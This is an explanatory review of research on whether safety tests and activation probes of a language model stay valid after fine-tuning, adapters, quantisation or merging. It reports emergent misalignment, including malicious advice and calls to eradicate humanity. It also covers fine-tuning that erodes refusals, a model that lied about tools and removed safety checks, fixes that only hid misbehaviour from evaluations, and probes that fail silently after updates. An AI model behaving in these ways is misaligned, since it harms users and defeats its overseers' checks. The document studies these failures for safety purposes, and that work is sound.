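# Whether an inspection of an AI model stays valid after its weights change

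## What an inspection of a model covers, and how its weights change afterwards

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Before release, the developer's staff and sometimes outside evaluators inspect the model by testing how it answers dangerous requests and studying the computation inside it. If they dislike what they find, they train it to behave differently. They do all this on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment. The model that people end up using often has different weights, because customers have trained it further on their own data, a hobbyist has compressed it to run on a laptop, or the developer has put a newer version behind the same name. Anyone who relies on a safety test needs to know whether the inspection results still hold for the changed model. The question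 also bears on an older dispute about how controllable AI is.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, made the optimistic case in that dispute in their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023), which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Much of the essay relies on comparing AIs with people. A child's brain is a black box to its parents, who can only reward, punish and set an example. They argue that an AI is a white box because a developer can read every weight, calculate which adjustments would bring about a wanted change in behaviour, and make them. They add that researchers can run many experiments on an AI and reset its memory each time, so the results are reproducible and the AI cannot adapt to the experimenters.

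In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) proposed replacing the disputed term "white box" with two facts. First, anyone who trains a language model can look at all its weights and activations (the numbers that its layers produce while it processes a text), and can run gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the model's error. Nobody can do this even to a mouse's brain. Second, if a model reliably answers "apple", a satisfying explanation of why it did not answer "banana" might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left could probably explain the fault quickly. Byrnes thought that neither fact was enough by itself to justify optimism or pessimism. In a comment on the post, Kaj Sotala expected researchers to learn to answer questions like the one about "banana" in less than a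 decade, provided that developers do not keep switching to designs that make the earlier work irrelevant.

Belrose's reply in the same thread makes clear that her argument does not need the explanation. She claims that developers can optimise the weights directly, and she thinks this holds for a very wide range of possible AI systems. Mikhail Samin (2023) objected in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* that being able to read and write the weights does not let anyone control what an AI thinks about, since a capable system with the wrong goals could score just as well in training. The objection is serious, but it would apply equally to a model whose weights never changed again.

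Byrnes also raised a narrower objection, to the passage on experiments. He expects the most powerful future AI to work more like a brain, rewriting its own weights as it thinks. Once such a system does anything, even reading the morning newspaper, he argues, the earlier experiments are "all invalid (or at least, open to question)", because the weights are no longer those that the experimenters studied. Byrnes exempted language models, which do not edit their weights while they work on an answer. The exemption is fair for a model whose weights stay fixed, but it is weaker for language models as products, because a customer's training job also changes the weights. The objection applies whenever the weights differ from those studied, whatever changed them.

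Belrose answered that researchers can include the learning in the experiment by letting the system learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. She granted that learning on the job is less stable than training on a fixed set of data. But she argued that the instability hurts a system's abilities as well as its alignment (roughly, how well its aims match what people want), so a critic needs a specific reason to think that alignment suffers significantly more, and in ways that nobody would notice during training and evaluation. She also pointed out that a developer can roll an AI back to an earlier state. The disagreement then depends on whether the changes that researchers try in the laboratory resemble those that happen after release, and whether a change that damages safe behaviour also visibly damages competence. On the second question there is some evidence against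 Belrose, since narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects while it stays capable (an effect known as emergent misalignment). Sam Marks, another researcher in the thread, agreed that access to the internals is a real advantage over the human case, but he worried about systems that developers align in a controlled laboratory and then release into a world where many of their interactions are difficult to monitor.

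### The ways of changing a model

An update is any change to the weights after the inspected version. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, lets uploaders record how one model descends from another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to draw the family trees of 1.86 million models. The trees contain four kinds of descent: fine-tuning, adapters, quantisation and merging.

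Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller and usually narrower dataset, such as a bank's customer-service transcripts. It can change every weight, though it typically changes each one only a little.

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a block of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter consists of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. The adapter has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W, but BA has an entry for every position in W. It can therefore change all 16.8 million weights, though only in the restricted patterns that a product of two such matrices can form.

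Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so going from 16 bits to 4 rounds each weight to the nearest available value. The rounding errors are not chosen for their effect on the model's behaviour. Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging them. It involves no new training, but it produces new weights that inspections of the original models did not cover.

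Inspectors of a model's internals mostly study its activations. A layer's activation for a given word is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is a direction in this space that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as harmful intent in a request. The simplest kind multiplies the activation a by a list of coefficients w, adds a constant b, and flags the text when the score w·a + b passes a threshold. Researchers fit w and b to the activations of one checkpoint. After an update, the same text produces a different a, but w and b stay the same, and the probe's scores still look normal whether or not they still indicate the property.

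### What has to be true for a result to carry over

The inspected version of a model has weights θ₀. An update changes them by Δ, so the deployed model has weights θ₀ + Δ. If an inspection established some property P at θ₀, for instance that the model refuses at least 99% of the requests in a set of questions about nerve agents, we can conclude that the deployed model also has P without inspecting it again only if we also assume that P holds at θ₀ + Δ for every Δ of the kind that updates produce.

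Δ need not be small. Any two checkpoints with the same layout of weights differ by some Δ, even if they were trained independently. If an update adds or removes layers, θ₀ + Δ is not defined, and the case for carrying a result over is weaker still. Whoever claims that a result carries over to updates "of the kind that occurs" therefore has to specify which updates those are. "Rank-8 adapters that accountants train on bookkeeping records" describes a narrow class, and one could test a sample of it and make a reasonable statistical claim about the rest. "Anything that a person with the weights might do" includes the work of someone trying to remove the refusals, and an average over typical updates gives no assurance against such a person.

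A test on θ₀ covers only the inputs in the test, so even before any update, concluding "refuses such questions" from "refused these questions" is an inference. Changing the weights adds another inference.

P can be one of three things, and each stops holding in a different way. A behavioural test result, like the 99% above, concerns only the model's inputs and outputs. It lapses when the outputs change, and anyone who can query the new version can repeat the test. A finding about internals, such as "this direction in layer 20 tracks harmful intent", can lapse even when the behaviour stays the same, because a model can reach the same answers through somewhat different activations. Checking it again requires the new weights, which outsiders often do not have. A trained-in behaviour is part of the model rather than knowledge about it. If a developer trained a model to refuse and a later update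 weakens the refusals, measuring again will reveal the loss, but only more training or a return to the old checkpoint will undo it. An update can therefore make a probe useless while a test result stays true, or leave the probe accurate on a model that now recognises harmful requests and complies with them.

### Who makes the changes, and who sees them

| Kind of change | Who makes it | What inspectors can see |
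|---|---|---|
| Customer fine-tune on a provider's service | A customer supplies the data; the provider's machines do the training | The provider holds the data and the new weights and can examine both; outside evaluators normally see neither |
| Public derivative of open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Everyone can examine the files if the maker uploads them; nobody else can if the maker keeps them |
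| Provider update | The model's developer | The developer's staff can see everything; outsiders depend on what the developer announces |
| Learning in use | The deployed system, or a training job that runs on what the system has met | The developer can save copies along the way, if it chooses to; systems differ in how much of the learning reaches the weights |

Outsiders can count only public derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and adds training, quantisation or merging; using the same architecture or code is not enough. Hugging Face's first million models took more than 1,000 days from March 2022, and the second million took 335, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025). The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's August report,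 gives 2.96 million public model repositories, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year. That is well over 2,000 new ones a day, though not all of them are derivatives.

The most common starting point is Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In March, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. The August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448, with 180 to 210 more arriving each day, compared with 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to a company statement reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The counts evidently use different definitions, and 151,448 seems the safer figure. Even at the August report's rate, someone publishes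 a new Qwen derivative every seven or eight minutes. If each evaluation took one day, keeping up with Qwen alone would require about two hundred teams working in parallel.

The original developer makes very few of these versions. The AI Wire reports that Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to GGUF, a file format that people use to run (mostly quantised) models on their own computers. The changes also accumulate. Laufer and colleagues describe a family tree in which one IBM language model, Granite 3.1, has eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantisations. Two of the fine-tunes had further descendants, bringing the tree to 146 derivatives over five generations. A model at the far end of that tree has weights θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ and so on. Each maker may have changed little from the version they started with, and possibly none of them compared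 the result with the version that IBM tested.

These figures leave out private deployments and use through a provider's interface, so they do not count customers' fine-tunes on private services or providers' own updates. There is only indirect evidence of how often providers revise their models. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average and concluded that frequent updates have become critical for staying relevant, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's series of releases. This pressure gives developers a reason to release a new version before anyone has finished studying the previous one.

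The same numbers can still support a decent case that inspections last. Most updates are minor and many are near-duplicates. People who quantise the same model to the same precision by the same method end up with almost the same weights, so one careful check could serve for all of them. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Checking some 44,000 models would therefore cover nearly everything that people download from the site. That is a lot of work, but automated tests could do much of it. A developer who hosts its own model can also inspect the new version whenever it likes, with better tools than it had the year before.

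The opposing view is that small changes to a model's weights can cause large changes in its behaviour, and that nobody checks all of the changed models. Even if 99.9% of Qwen's derivatives kept some safety property, about 150 would have lost it, and no one would know which. Download counts are an imperfect guide to where the harm would fall, because a single download can supply a service with many users, and a company that fine-tunes its copy in private doesn't appear in the count again. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models on the site had a model card, the document in which a maker describes a model's uses and risks, and that the cards tend to get shorter from parent to child. A person who downloads one of the remaining third has no description from its maker of what changed.

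## How small weight updates change behaviour broadly

If slight changes to a model's weights had only slight effects on its behaviour, the developer's test results would remain a fair guide to most of its derivatives. Since 2023 several research groups have checked whether the effects are slight, usually by fine-tuning a model on a narrow dataset and then asking it about something else.

### Narrow data with broad effects

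In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists a few examples, including instructions for users to electrocute themselves, a suggestion to use violence to make quick cash and a call to eradicate humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

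Betley's group measured misalignment by having another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not inflate the rate. Their headline figure was 20%, but it came from eight questions they chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions that Betley's group had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, though it is still high for a model that talks to many people.

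The study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to a press summary by Nature Asia, the effect arises in several models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and how it spreads from one task to another remains unclear. Nature Asia also reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did, and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of the selected questions, while the original gave none.

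According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise in controls where Betley's group trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the request framed as educational. The educational data also taught the model to write vulnerable programs, but the apparent reason for writing them was different, and so the examples implied something different about the assistant. A developer who tried to predict which updates were dangerous from their subject or the amount of training would have put the harmful update and the harmless one in the same class.

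*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) then showed that the effect does not depend on code. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and for each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, and stayed aligned after training on the correct ones. When a model trained on bad car maintenance advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so skimming the training data may not be enough to catch such answers.

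Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning instead of example answers, so the model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers made o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, misaligned too. A score gives the model far less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training brings out something the model already contains.

### Harmless data, and data that look like noise

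Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals when the training data contains nothing harmful. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that as few as ten demonstrations of an assistant that always accepts instructions could undo much of a model's safety training, and that ordinary instruction datasets could weaken it too.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two newer models on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. Compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A certificate that each model refused at least 95% of these requests would have been true when the models were inspected but false after the update.

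When Bach and colleagues trained Qwen on the 3,000 examples that most strongly affected its weights, harmful compliance reached 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for examples with a moderate effect. The examples with the strongest effect were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification, which conflict with the aligned model's tendency to answer at length. Choosing examples that affect the weights less is one of several ways to limit the loss of safety during training.

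Losing refusals and emergent misalignment are different failures, and a test for one can miss the other. A model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, while an emergently misaligned model gives harmful responses to people who didn't ask for them. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, ran their misaligned models through StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found no strong signal. A developer that re-ran only its refusal tests after an update like Betley's might well conclude that nothing had changed.

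In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described another route, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered with cats, although anyone reading its training set would have seen only three-digit numbers.

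In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per dataset and found that the effect was real but fragile. It was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights directly. A preference for dolphins never passed to the student, and Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

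The student also had to see the same system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, in training and in testing. One student trained under Qwen's default prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt and in 12.9% when the prompt was empty. Another, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. That seems right for anyone who hopes to exploit it, but it is less reassuring for testers, because adapters are the usual way to fine-tune and a test under the wrong prompt would have missed nearly all of the effect in the second student.

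### Why the size of an update does not bound its effect

A simplified calculation shows how a tiny update can reverse a decision. Take a weight matrix W with a norm of 100, which means that W can stretch the length of an input by a factor of at most 100. Fine-tuning adds a rank-one update,

Δ = 0.5·u·vᵀ,

where u and v are vectors of length 1. The update has a norm of 0.5, half a percent of W's. When an activation h arrives, the update contributes 0.5·(v·h)·u to the output. In words, it measures how far h extends along v, takes half of that, and pushes the output by that amount along u.

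Suppose the output's component along u works as a compliance score, so the model complies with a request if the score is above 0 and refuses if it is below. A certain harmful request has a score of −4, and its activation has a component of 20 along v. The update adds 0.5 × 20 = 10 to the score, raising it to +6, so the model complies. A request whose activation has no component along v produces the same output as before.

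Δ can move any output by at most 0.5 times the length of h. But behaviour depends on whether the score crosses 0, and here it was only 4 away. For an activation of length 20, the update's size alone guarantees a refusal only if its norm is below 4/20 = 0.2, or 0.2% of W's norm. To get this guarantee for every harmful request, a developer would need to know which request is nearest the threshold, and nobody knows that.

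The direction of an update matters far more than its size. If u and v pointed in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation of length 20 would typically have a component of about 20/64 ≈ 0.3 along v, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. The output would move by about 0.16, and only about 0.002 of that would fall along the compliance direction. An update of the same size would therefore leave the score almost exactly at −4. But the directions of training updates are not random, and some of those that reduce error on the training data may also lead the model out of a refusal.

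Subliminal learning has a similar structure. When Nief and colleagues split the adapters into rank-one parts, the largest part alone reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64. Most of the effect also remained when they switched the adapters on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt. The effect nearly vanished when they switched the adapters on everywhere else, so the word seems to have served as v.

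In a full network the changes also pass from layer to layer. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints*, write a layer's output as y = f(Wh), where f is a simple function applied to each entry. If fine-tuning changes the layer's weights by ΔW and the incoming activation by Δh, the output changes by approximately

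Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀),

where the subscript 0 marks the values in the safe model and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The term ΔW h₀ is the layer's own update at work, as in the example above. The term W₀Δh is a shift that arrives from earlier layers, and the old weights can magnify it: with a norm of 100, a shift of length 0.1 can become one of length 10.

Peng and colleagues infer that limiting only the weight changes cannot preserve safety, and they propose limiting the activations as well. However, a strict enough limit on all the weights would work, because for a given text Δh can arise only from earlier weight changes. The formula shows how strict the limit would have to be, since small changes in early layers can grow as they pass through the network.

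A 2024 study by ShengYun Peng and others shifted the weights of aligned models by growing amounts and recorded how often each altered model answered harmful requests. The models stayed safe within a region around their original weights, which the researchers called a safety basin, but safety collapsed abruptly at its edge. They measured the basin's size with a score named VISAGE, which averages the model's safety margin (100% minus the rate of harmful compliance) over many random directions and distances of weight change.

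VISAGE samples random directions, and the calculation above shows why those tend to be harmless. So a wide basin is reassuring about accidental disturbances, but an update much smaller than the basin's average radius can still leave it in the direction that training found. Bach and colleagues computed VISAGE from 100 random directions before and after the harmless fine-tuning on Dolly. It fell from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuned models were therefore less safe and closer to the edge of the basin, which leaves less room for the next update.

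### What changes inside the model

In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the simplest setting that still produces emergent misalignment. They found that a rank-one adapter was enough, and that a model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. They also reported an abrupt transition in training, when the adapter's direction changed within a short stretch of steps. If this held generally, a developer could watch for the change and stop training when it appeared.

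Rao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At each step, they compared the adapter's positions five steps earlier and five steps later to see whether its path was straight or doubling back. They saw a sudden turn around step 200 of the first phase and none in the later phases, although the model's behaviour kept changing. A sharp turn may therefore accompany misalignment in one run but not the next, so it is an unreliable warning sign.

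Soligo's group proposed a more general mechanism. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned answers, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction to an aligned model's activations made it misbehave. Removing it from several misaligned models, which had trained on different data, made them behave better. The directions from different models were also very similar. This suggested that all these updates push activations along a single "misalignment direction".

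Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that how similar the directions are depends on the form of the training data. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The similarity between the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction cut the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction, as an auditor who assumed a universal direction might do, raised it to 15.28%.

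Wang and colleagues at OpenAI gave the most detailed account of the mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, here of 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and tested which of these could cause or suppress misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions reduced them. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model in their set from every aligned one.

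One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the text it reads before any fine-tuning. The easiest way for it to fit training data containing bad advice is to strengthen a character who gives bad advice, which also strengthens that character's other habits. After this training, references to a "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models. The explanation also fits a result on models that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made them about as misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o, so the loss of safety training can't be the only cause.

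In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, reached a related idea by a simpler method. They ran a model once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be kind, and called the difference in its activations a "persona vector". Narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such vectors, and these shifts could account for the misaligned behaviour.

Li and colleagues objected that a model that had simply become an evil character should be evil about everything. They collected 822 real user questions that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and measured each question's distance from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models tended to give worse answers to questions closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure uses the best layer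 for each model, which makes the correlation look stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. On a wider set of questions, models that they had only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

The finding is evidence against a complete change of character, but it does not refute the persona account, because training could make a harmful persona more active on text that resembles the training data. Olmo, one of the four models in the comparison, also showed nearly the same correlation whether Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code or just told it to be evil (−0.65 and −0.66). If misbehaviour spreads outwards from the training data, a developer who has those data can work out which questions an inspection should test first.

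Another proposal, from Boyi Wei and colleagues in 2024, is that a model's safe behaviour depends on a small share of its weights, which would explain why harmless training can spoil refusals while leaving other abilities intact. Bach and colleagues found modest support for this. The training examples that did the most harm pushed weights in the final layer back towards their values before safety training more than milder examples did, but the middle layers showed no such difference. The correlations were weak to moderate (between 0.18 and 0.41). The affected parts of the final layer also differed between Qwen and Llama, so a list of critical weights from one model could not be reused to protect another.

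### How often it happens, and how easily it can be undone

One argument against alarm is that fine-tuning on insecure code does not reliably change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, and a twin of each on secure code. They then had every model complete 240 neutral sentence beginnings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure twin of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure one described tracking the person down with a gun. The effect replicated in GPT-4o, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs, which used different random seeds. Three others showed it in one run.

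Misalignment was more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67 with size), and consistent cases occurred only above 200 billion parameters. Most hobbyist derivatives start from much smaller models, but the most capable models are large. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models with the best alignment beforehand lost the most alignment.

These low rates also come from training on insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, including the small ones. Li and colleagues rewrote advice data as code and code data as advice, keeping the content the same, and the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%. They suggest that training on advice affects answers to testers' open questions more easily because advice resembles those questions.

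The timing of misalignment follows the same division. With insecure code, models had learned on average 93% of the task before misalignment appeared, so a developer could often stop early and lose little. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the learning, and stopping before then always left more than a tenth of the task unlearned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for risky financial advice on Qwen2.5-32B, where misalignment mostly grew steadily as the error on the training data fell.

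A customer's data are also unlikely to be as bad as the researchers' data. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, and broad misalignment appeared only when a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was wrong. They also trained GPT-4o on mistakes that people had really made, including vulnerable functions from public code, and misalignment stayed below 1% as long as the model remained coherent. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. These results suggest that an ordinary business that fine-tunes a model on decent data is unlikely to produce a malicious one. Fine-tuning can still weaken the model's refusals, even when none of the data are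 bad.

Low misalignment rates may partly reflect the exact wording of the test questions. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens (fragments of text) to the end of Betley's eight questions, which left their meaning largely unchanged. The average spread in scores across these variants was between 51 and 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in different ways. For example, one might deceive where another discriminates. They trained each combination only once, so each model's pattern of misbehaviour may partly reflect the variation between random seeds that Schreiber and Goldstein saw.

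A score of zero on a misalignment test can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tests. The resulting model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, yet it lied more often about using tools it did not have and was more likely to remove safety checks. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model than in its honest counterpart. In the mixed datasets, the same feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the behavioural test still found nothing. This is evidence for the optimists, because access to the internals gave a warning that the behavioural test did not, although getting that warning required the new weights.

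Misalignment looked easy to repair in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They took a version of GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered it to 0.5%. The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests. Some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps, and the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

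Rao and colleagues trained a model on alternating rounds of risky and safe advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and another round of risky advice failed to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and they could misalign the repaired model again. Domingues and colleagues cite further work in which some interventions only hid the problem, so that models passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved when a particular context triggered it. Restoring the original checkpoint is safer than more training, but it requires having kept a copy and knowing that the model needs repair.

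## Whether probes trained on one version still work on the next

A probe can flag a harmful request before the model starts to answer, and it takes little extra compute because it reads activations the model already produces. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that Google has already drawn on research into such probes for its Gemini models. A developer that relies on a probe needs to know whether it still works after the next update.

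The developer usually fits the probe's coefficients w and b once, by running harmful and harmless prompts through the inspected version. Then it chooses an alarm threshold T. It might score 1,000 other harmless prompts and set T at about the tenth-highest score, so that the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs flagged, is 1%. Even at that rate, a service that receives a million harmless requests gets 10,000 false alarms.

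To test whether the probe still works after an update, researchers keep w, b and T fixed and apply them to the updated model's activations. They can then measure the AUROC, which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing T doesn't affect it. They can also measure the operating point, meaning the shares of harmless and harmful prompts that score above T.

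### How a probe can rank well and still raise the wrong alarms

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Suppose also that the scores for harmful prompts have the same spread around a mean of 3, so the probe catches 75% of them. If an update then adds 0.5 to every score, the probe flags any harmless prompt whose old score was above 1.83, which is 3.4% of them.

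| Shift in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |

The AUROC stays the same because the probe's scores still rank the prompts in the same order. A developer who checked only the AUROC would see no difference between a probe that now misses most harmful requests and one that flags one harmless request in eleven.

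### Which updates damage the ranking

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured the AUROC of frozen probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after twelve kinds of update. Duan used probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous (which Duan calls refusal-compliance). Each probe was tested at six layers with five random seeds. This gave 2,520 combinations, or cells, after excluding some quantised versions of Gemma that were not publicly available.

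Duan set the criteria before the full run. A cell counted only if the probe's AUROC on the original model was at least 0.75. Duan called a fall of 0.05 or more a "big drop" and considered a probe to have failed outright if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
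| LoRA adapter, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, added into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA (adapter trained on a quantised model) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning fits the earlier calculation, in which the direction of a weight change mattered far more than its size. Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve what the model computes, and its rounding errors have no particular direction. Keeping the adapter separate or merging it into the weights made no difference, so the damage comes from the weight change, not from how the model is served.

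Probes have a good record of working after quantisation, but the model's behaviour may still change. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 submission on compressed models, which found that a probe can still recognise harmful requests after the model has stopped refusing them.

Over all the updates, the share of cells with a big drop was 57% for personal-information probes, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information, which may partly explain the 57%. But fine-tuning on safety data left the refusal-compliance probes fairly stable, so training a behaviour does not always degrade the probe most closely related to it. The high-stakes prompts were synthetic, and Duan treats that result as a diagnostic.

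All 2,520 cells come from two models, and the separate and merged adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells, so there is less evidence than the number of cells suggests. The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is probably real, because it appeared in both models and remained when the cutoff for a big drop was changed. The exact rates could easily be different for other models.

Duan also tried to predict the damage from facts known before the updated model is evaluated, such as the kind of update and the probe's original accuracy. When 30% of the cells could be re-checked, the best predictor found a share of the big drops up to 38 percentage points higher than simpler rankings did. On a model that was not in its training data, it did little better than a lookup table, so it is less useful to a developer with a new model. Duan recommends using it to decide which probes to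 re-check first, not as a substitute for re-checking.

### What happens to the alarm

Shire and Kim measured the operating point across 16 updates between public versions of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, giving 18 combinations of update and dataset. For each combination, they trained a linear probe on harmful and harmless prompts, chose the best layer on the old version, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

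Nine cells mostly compared a base model, trained only to continue text, with its instruction-tuned version, trained to answer users. The false-positive rate at the frozen threshold at least doubled in eight of them. The largest rise was in Mistral-7B, from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts, while the AUROC barely changed (0.917 to 0.911). The probe also caught more harmful prompts than before (79%, up from 40%), so a test that used only harmful prompts would have made the probe look better after the update.

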